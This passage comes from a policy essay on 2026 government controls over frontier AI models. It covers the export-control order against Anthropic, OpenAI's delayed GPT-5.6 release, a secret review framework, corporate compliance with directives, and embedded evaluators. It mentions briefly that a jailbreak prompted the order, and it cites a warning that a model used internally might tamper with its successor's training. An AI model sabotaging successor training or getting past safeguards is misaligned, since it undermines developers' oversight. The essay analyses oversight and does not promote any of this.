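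The government could answer that distillation lets a foreign user extract much of a model's ability just by asking it questions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government another argument, which is that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and answers that helped someone build a cyberweapon might fit that definition. But the order covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. BIS narrowed its own position on remote access in November 2026, but that change concerned rented computing power.

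Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems stronger as applied to ordinary users, but the government had a better case for controlling the model weights.

The department also decided quickly and alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Satellite licensing in the 1990s had shown the danger of leaving such decisions to one department, though that department was too lenient.

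### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans, and the order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build a nationality check. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

Business customers made screening harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a foreign employee might use a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated program. If an American bank built Fable 5 into its software, Anthropic would see requests from the bank but could not tell which employees had made them, so the bank would have to do the screening.

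Shutting out everyone was therefore the only way Anthropic could be sure of complying that night. This also cut off the company's own foreign staff, some of whom, Rozenshtein points out, might have been best able to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic kept its older models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could switch to those instead of leaving. The company gave no figure for lost revenue in its announcements.

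### What Anthropic gave to have the order lifted

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend rather than sue, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

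In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the earlier safeguards did. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

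Anthropic said in its own announcement that it would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. These commitments were also a smaller concession for Anthropic than for a company that opposed regulation. Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models if the law protected companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

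The government gave up its demand for perfect safeguards, if it ever seriously made one, but kept its power over Anthropic. Lutnick's final letter, which Spencer Fane quotes, allows the department to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for deciding this and promises no notice, hearing or appeal, so in practice only the department can interpret the conditions under which Anthropic sells its models.

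Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later, which probably removed the need for a ruling. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company better results than litigation. This fits Anthropic's experience. It settled with Lutnick in under three weeks, while its case against the Pentagon took more than six months to reach a ruling, which went against it. But if a company always settles, the government can base its next order on the same untested legal theory.

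### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request. According to The Stack, Bloomberg reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. The total may have been somewhat higher if others had access directly. OpenAI told Fortune that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved customers one by one.

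CAISI tested the models while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had approved a general launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

The official was right about the law, since the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI had told customers it was holding the models back at the government's request, and it released them only after the government finished testing. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes a researcher who calls the arrangement "a backdoor licensing regime".

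The government's request to OpenAI and its order to Anthropic appear to have had much the same result. Both companies restricted their best models for two to three weeks, objected in public and sent engineers to Washington. This could mean that leading AI companies will do what the government asks even when the law doesn't compel them. But OpenAI may also have complied because it had just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline and wanted to avoid a similar order. In June, a person familiar with the Anthropic order predicted its effect to Axios, saying that "companies will not screw with the White House."

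The evidence on OpenAI's motives is mixed. Axios reports that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the Anthropic order, so it did not begin cooperating out of fear of that order. But showing officials a model costs much less than withholding it from nearly every customer, and the request to withhold it came later.

OpenAI also had less to lose than Anthropic. It had not yet launched GPT-5.6, so it delayed new sales instead of taking a product away from customers. Its closest competitor's best public model was offline when OpenAI agreed to the delay, which made waiting safer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a general release within a couple of weeks, while Anthropic did not know on June 12 how long its shutdown would last.

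Anthropic's behaviour is a better comparison because it involves one company and one set of officials. Anthropic dropped the South Korean company when the government asked, at little cost. It rejected the much more expensive demand to withdraw Fable 5, even though officials say they had already threatened export controls. It then obeyed the order within hours. This suggests that the cost of a request matters a great deal and that legal force can overcome it. Three decisions by one company are still a small sample, and Anthropic may have resisted at 1 p.m. partly because it did not believe the government would carry out its threat, an assumption no AI company could safely make after June 12.

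### The reaction abroad

Foreign customers learned that an American official could, without warning, switch off a product they relied on. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said British hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when they lost access to it. At a G7 meeting in France on June 17, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

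Many of these politicians already wanted Europe to depend less on American technology. The European Commission had proposed a package of measures earlier in June to reduce this dependence, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with similar aims the week before the order, so neither was a response to it. The large losses that a think tank predicted for American cloud companies after the Snowden disclosures never became visible. Leaving Anthropic is easier than leaving a cloud provider, because a customer can often switch to a different model with modest changes to its software. But the obvious alternatives, from OpenAI and Google, are subject to the same government.

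### Secret rules for new models

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework the June executive order called for. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the framework at the White House the next day.

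*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business newspaper's account of the meeting, reports that the government may examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers models based on their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks, but the threshold is classified. The article also reports that the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security led the design of the tests, that no single official was in charge of the system, and that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

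The framework covers closed models, which run on the developer's own computers, but not open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd choice if the aim is to prevent misuse. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every copy ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so a review before release is the government's only real chance to restrict an open-weight model.

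The companies disagreed about what should replace the secret arrangement. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests and a government power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI wanted one federal standard in place of state laws. Google proposed an independent body, under federal supervision, to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open models, arguing that such models improve competition and cyber defence. Each proposal suits the business of the company that made it to some degree, although Anthropic was asking for a stronger version of a power the government had just used against it.

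Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting, asking what standards it used and questioning the basis for the Anthropic order. In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework's publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, so the companies that knew the rules were mostly large. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared later in September.

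One advantage of secrecy for the government is that AI developers cannot design a model to fall just below a classified threshold, the way Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below a public limit. But developers also cannot be sure that their models are below the threshold, so their safest course is to show the government every important model and wait for an answer.

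## When companies comply, and how far AI controls can rely on it

### The price of breaking a rule

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects the violation to bring in more than it costs. The expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so breaking the rule pays when

G > p × F

where G is the profit from the violation, F is the penalty, and p is the probability that the government discovers the violation and punishes it. The company breaks even when p equals G divided by F.

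BIS put Seagate's profit from the violation at less than half of the $300 million penalty, so the break-even chance of punishment was below one half. Suppose the profit was just under $150 million and export violations come to light about a third of the time, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate for corporate fraud. The expected penalty would then be $100 million, and a company in Seagate's position would come out almost $50 million ahead on average. With the maximum legal penalty of about $2.2 billion, the violation would have been profitable on average only if the chance of punishment was below about 7%.

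Seagate could also pay the fine in quarterly instalments over five years. If it could earn 2% a quarter on its money, the instalments were worth about $250 million when the first fell due. That raises the highest possible break-even probability from 50% to 60%.

Seagate announced its sales, so BIS did not have to discover them. The risk for Seagate was that BIS would reject its reading of the rule and take action against the company.

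A violation can bring penalties beyond fines. BIS also required Seagate to undergo audits for several years and imposed a suspended five-year denial of export privileges. If punishment had cost Seagate another $450 million in lost licences, customers and reputation, the total would have been $750 million and the break-even probability at most 20%. Prison threatens the people who make the decision, such as Cadence's sales staff, whereas their employer paid the fines.

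### Governments that would rather not punish

A government partly chooses how likely it is to punish firms that break its rules. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2014) studies this choice with a game-theoretic model, in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. When a government stops its firms from trading with a rival country, they may lose customers to foreign competitors, so the government often has a reason not to enforce its own sanctions.

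In the model, sanctions are more likely to succeed when the home country's firms have a moderate share of the target's market. This may be because firms with a tiny share have little to withhold, while a government whose firms dominate the market has the most to lose by making them leave. The model also predicts that governments tend to impose sanctions when conditions are unfavourable to success, perhaps because a target that expects sanctions to work gives in to the threat.

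Nvidia's position in China in 2025 fits this model well. The Trump administration wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips and had negotiated a share of the revenue, while its investigators were supposed to police the same trade. The Applied Materials case fits less well, because BIS imposed the largest fine the law allowed even though the company's competitors were ready to supply SMIC.

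The same conflict arises when a government restricts an AI model. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, security experts warned that Chinese models were only months behind. The longer the order lasted, the more reason foreign customers would have had to try them.

### Do penalties deter companies?

The closest evidence comes from economic sanctions. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) studied penalties imposed between 2003 and 2015 by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that enforces US sanctions. It found that the penalties reduced American trade with sanctioned countries. But it measured trade rather than violations, so part of the fall may have come from cautious companies giving up legal business.

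Around 2009 OFAC moved from many small fines to a few very large ones, which the think tank CNAS (2019) describes as a shift from "fishing" to "whale-hunting". Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counts only 12 public cases in 2024 and 17 in 2023. Penalties totaled about $49 million in 2024 and $1.5 billion in 2023, so a few cases can dominate a year. Large fines may deter executives even though a dozen cases a year would hardly worry one who calculated the odds, because people remember a competitor's huge penalty better than they remember how rare such penalties are.

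Research on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. A 2014 review combined ten studies of punitive sanctions and found no significant effect on offending by companies, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website. The studies compared different companies instead of following the same ones over time, which could hide a real effect because governments punish the worst offenders most.

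*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) analysed 58 studies and found a consistent deterrent effect only when governments combined several measures. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy deterred companies significantly, and the results varied between studies. A commentary on this analysis, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, attributes much of the deterrence to more frequent inspections. For export controls, this suggests that visiting foreign data centres more often would probably deter more violations than raising the maximum fine again.

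### The episodes compared

The table lists the main episodes by the year each began. "Host" marks a directive from a government other than the company's own.

| Episode | Legal force | Cost of obeying | Could outsiders see the conduct? | Response | Time until it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and British engines, 1940 | Request | Probably little | Yes | Refused | Almost none |
| US carmakers, 1942 | Binding order | All civilian car sales | Yes | Obeyed | None |
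| Telegraph companies, 1945–75 | Request | Legal risk | No | Obeyed | 30 years |
| Steel companies, 1952 | Binding order | Control of their mills | Yes | Obeyed under protest, sued and won | None |
| Toshiba Machine, 1981–84 | Regulation | $27.7 million in sales | No | Evaded | Two to three years |
| Browser and software makers, 1990s | Regulation | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more | Yes | Complied to the letter and lobbied | None |
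| Loral and Hughes, 1995–96 | Regulation | Riskier launches | Partly | Broke the rule | Three months or less |
| Telephone companies, 2001–05 | Request | Legal risk | No | Mostly obeyed | About four years |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Binding order | Legal risk | Only the government | Refused, then obeyed | Nearly seven years for the public |
| Cadence, 2015–20 | Regulation | $45 million in sales | No | Staff evaded | Up to six years |
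| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Binding order | Trust of customers abroad | Yes | Refused | None |
| LinkedIn in Russia, 2016 | Regulation (host) | Moving its data | Yes | Did not obey and was blocked | Known by the 2016 court case |
| Apple in China, 2018 | Regulation (host) | Control over customers' data | Yes | Obeyed | None |
| 3M, 2020 | Request | Sales to Canada and Latin America | Yes | Refused and bargained | None |
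| TSMC and Huawei, from 2020 | Regulation (host) | Nearly $5 billion a year | Only direct sales | Stopped direct sales; dies still reached Huawei | Unknown |
| Seagate, 2020–21 | Regulation | $1.1 billion in sales | Yes | Relied on its own reading | None |
| Meta's data transfers, 2020–23 | Regulation (host) | About $11 billion a year | Yes | Continued until the law changed | None |
| Applied Materials, 2021–22 | Binding order | $126 million in sales | No | Relied on its own reading | Up to 17 months |
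| Nvidia's modified chips, 2022–25 | Regulation | Billions of dollars a year | Yes | Complied to the letter | None |
| Apple in Britain, 2025 | Binding order (host) | Withdrawing a free feature | Only after a leak | Partly complied and sued | About a month |
| Apple, Google and TikTok, 2025 | Regulation | Little | Yes | Obeyed until officials promised immunity | None |
| Chinese buyers of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, 2025 | Informal instruction | Probably little | Mainly officials | Obeyed | Weeks at most |
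| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Contract term | Little money, but two uses it opposed | Yes | Refused | None |
| Anthropic, afternoon of June 12, 2026 | Request | Its two newest models | Yes | Declined | Hours |
| Anthropic, evening of June 12, 2026 | Binding order | Its two newest models | Yes | Obeyed under protest | Hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | Request | A 13-day delay | Yes | Obeyed | None |

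### Four possible causes

Of the factors that may affect compliance, legal force has the best evidence, because some companies received a weak directive and then a strong one. American carmakers kept making cars in 1941 and stopped when the government ordered them to, although Pearl Harbor came in between. Yahoo gave in when prosecutors asked for a daily fine. Anthropic declined a demand on the afternoon of June 12 and obeyed the same demand that evening. However, OpenAI and the telegraph companies obeyed requests, Apple refused a court order, and Toshiba Machine broke a clear prohibition.

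Toshiba Machine and Cadence's staff could hope that nobody would notice. All the proven deception in the table happened out of public view, but this is partly by definition, since a company cannot conceal what everyone can see. TSMC is a better test because the same rule applied to its visible and hidden sales. It stopped selling to Huawei directly, but either did not notice or did not ask who was behind a large order from Sophgo. Visibility does not guarantee compliance, however. Meta openly moved Europeans' data across the Atlantic for almost three years because it could afford the fine.

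Clear rules change how companies resist. The vague rule on Huawei let Seagate adopt a reading that suited it, whereas Nvidia faced exact numerical limits and designed chips just below them. A clear threshold therefore prevents illegal sales better than it prevents legal sales the government doesn't want. Beijing's guidance on the H200 was also vague, but it didn't give buyers the freedom Seagate had, because they had to ask officials about each purchase before the chips could enter China.

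The government's own consistency is the hardest cause to test. Early and Preble found that OFAC enforced sanctions more leniently two years into Trump's first term, even as the administration relied heavily on them. Companies that notice such a change can be expected to take more risks. But President Trump's promise not to enforce the TikTok law might not bind a later president, and Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until the Justice Department gave them written assurances. When a government is unreliable, companies seem more willing to break its rules if they expect to profit before policy changes, and more cautious if their liability will last longer than a promise not to enforce the law.

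Companies have most reliably obeyed enforceable orders about conduct that outsiders can check. Apple and Meta are exceptions, and the table leaves out the many companies that obeyed in secret.

### What outsiders can see at an AI company

A government can easily check whether a company has withdrawn a hosted model, which runs on the company's own or its cloud provider's computers. On June 12 anyone with an account could see when Fable 5 stopped working. But the same order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model, and outsiders had to rely on the company's word for whether it had complied with that part.

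The security of a model's weights is harder to observe than chip shipments, which leave invoices and customs records. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's security is weak until someone steals the file, and a careful thief may leave no sign. Research know-how is even harder to track, because an engineer can explain a training method to a foreign colleague in conversation.

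Export controls also miss most internal use. If only American employees use a model inside the United States, nothing has been exported, however powerful the model is.

Little is public about the models that companies keep for themselves. OpenAI has promised to let outside assessors study some of its unreleased models, which confirms that it has them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor. The White House framework's review of up to 30 days before release could come too late to prevent that.

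The best public evidence on internal use comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

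These figures give a rough idea of how much a limit on internal use could slow a company. At twice the old rate, a company makes a year's worth of progress in six months. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would advance at 1.2 times the old rate without AI and make about seven months' progress in the same period. If it obeyed an order to stop using AI for research for those six months, it would lose nearly five months of progress at the old rate. A ban on only the newest model would slow the company less, because staff could use older ones.

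In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that Dario Amodei had proposed legislation to limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. A company that secretly broke this limit would gain a large lead over competitors that obeyed it, and would be unlikely to be caught unless employees disclosed the violation or outsiders could inspect its work.

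### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR's team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

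Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. But the company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version under this arrangement and calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was literally accurate, but a reader would have assumed a smaller number.

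METR also said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When the British committee asked for the full report, White refused because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is better only if METR is independent.

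SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government that can compel a bank to cooperate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, which answers part of the criticism. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious weakness, because it could do so just when it had something to hide.

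OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

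In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how its level of access limits its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the study, perhaps too much for a definite finding.

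Evaluators with this kind of access could tell a government whether a company had stopped using a model internally. But their current job is to study safety and publish reports, and no law requires companies to let them check compliance with a directive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way of paying them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The partnership may make Accenture reluctant to criticize Anthropic.

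### Other remedies

Location checks on chips would address diversion. McGuire argues that the Nvidia hearings showed the risk of outsourcing export-control enforcement to private companies, and that investigators need to find out exactly how many chips went to which data centres. Location data would make that count much easier, but it would not show who was renting the chips or who really owned the data centre, which were the harder questions about Megaspeed.

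Employees often know about violations that inspectors cannot see. Insiders exposed both Toshiba Machine's sale and AT&T's help to the NSA. Protection from dismissal would encourage more of them to come forward, especially helping with model weight security and internal use of models, where violations leave few outside traces. The protection has to cover disclosure to an authority that can read classified orders, because otherwise an employee who reports an abuse of a secret directive may commit a crime. Companies can also report their own violations, and CNAS argues that rewarding them for doing so complements large fines.

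Penalties scaled to revenue would fix a narrower problem, which is that the civil maximum for an export violation depends on the value of the transaction. The maximum can be enormous for hard drive sales, but a company that lets a foreign employee use a forbidden model sells nothing, so it faces only the fixed maximum of $374,474 per violation. A maximum of 4% of annual revenue, as in the GDPR, would be $400 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs* puts Seagate's 2021 revenue at $10.7 billion, so its maximum would have been about $430 million, much lower than the $2.2 billion the existing law allowed. A revenue-based maximum should therefore supplement the present one rather than replace it.

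Statutory procedure would mainly restrain the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified American threshold for reviewing models with the EU's AI Act, which publishes the regulator's powers to demand information and test models. A statute could also require written reasons, a workable deadline and a quick appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections when officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two models. In a real emergency the government may have to act before hearing from the company, but the order could then expire unless officials justified it. Temporary denials of export privileges already work this way and last up to 180 days.

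### Are AI companies too important to punish?

The case for doubting the government's threats is strong. The military kept using Claude after Hegseth called Anthropic a risk, and the Commerce Department lifted its June order after 18 days. BIS suspended the denial orders against Seagate and Applied Materials. Enforcing them would have disrupted supplies for many American customers, and companies can see that. If a few AI companies come to supply the armed forces, hospitals and banks, a threat to close one of these AI companies will be even less believable.

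But the government did punish Anthropic in 2026, when it was already one of the leading AI companies. Between 2010 and 2021, OFAC also fined the most prominent American violators about five times as much, on average, as the least prominent. The problem is therefore with penalties that would hurt the country as well as the company. A large fine, the suspension of a single model or the prosecution of an executive would hurt customers less, so a company has more reason to believe the government will impose it.

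A company's importance protects it less when it negotiates alone. RUSI points out that without common standards, each AI company has to negotiate its own terms with the government, and that a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. On this view, the government may be able to bully any single company even if it is too weak to punish the whole industry.

### Obeying a bad directive

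Compliance doesn't make anyone safer if the directive is unwise or unlawful, and a fully compliant industry would carry out such directives more efficiently. The telegraph companies helped the NSA watch antiwar activists by complying, and many security experts thought the June 2026 order to Anthropic weakened cyber defence.

This objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the government wants done. If it orders a company to withhold a model, the company can obey while it sues, then restore the model if it wins. The steel companies gave up their mills in April 1952 and had them back within two months. Delay can still be expensive, as it was for Anthropic's customers, but most of the damage stops when the order ends.

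Surveillance is harder to undo. A court cannot make an agency forget the messages it has read, and the people who sent them usually never learn that they have grounds to sue. A mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon is just as irreversible. A judge should approve directives with irreversible effects before a company carries them out. Yahoo insisted on a court order in 2007 and lost, but judges at least examined the surveillance. No court did that while the telegraph companies were handing over their customers' messages.
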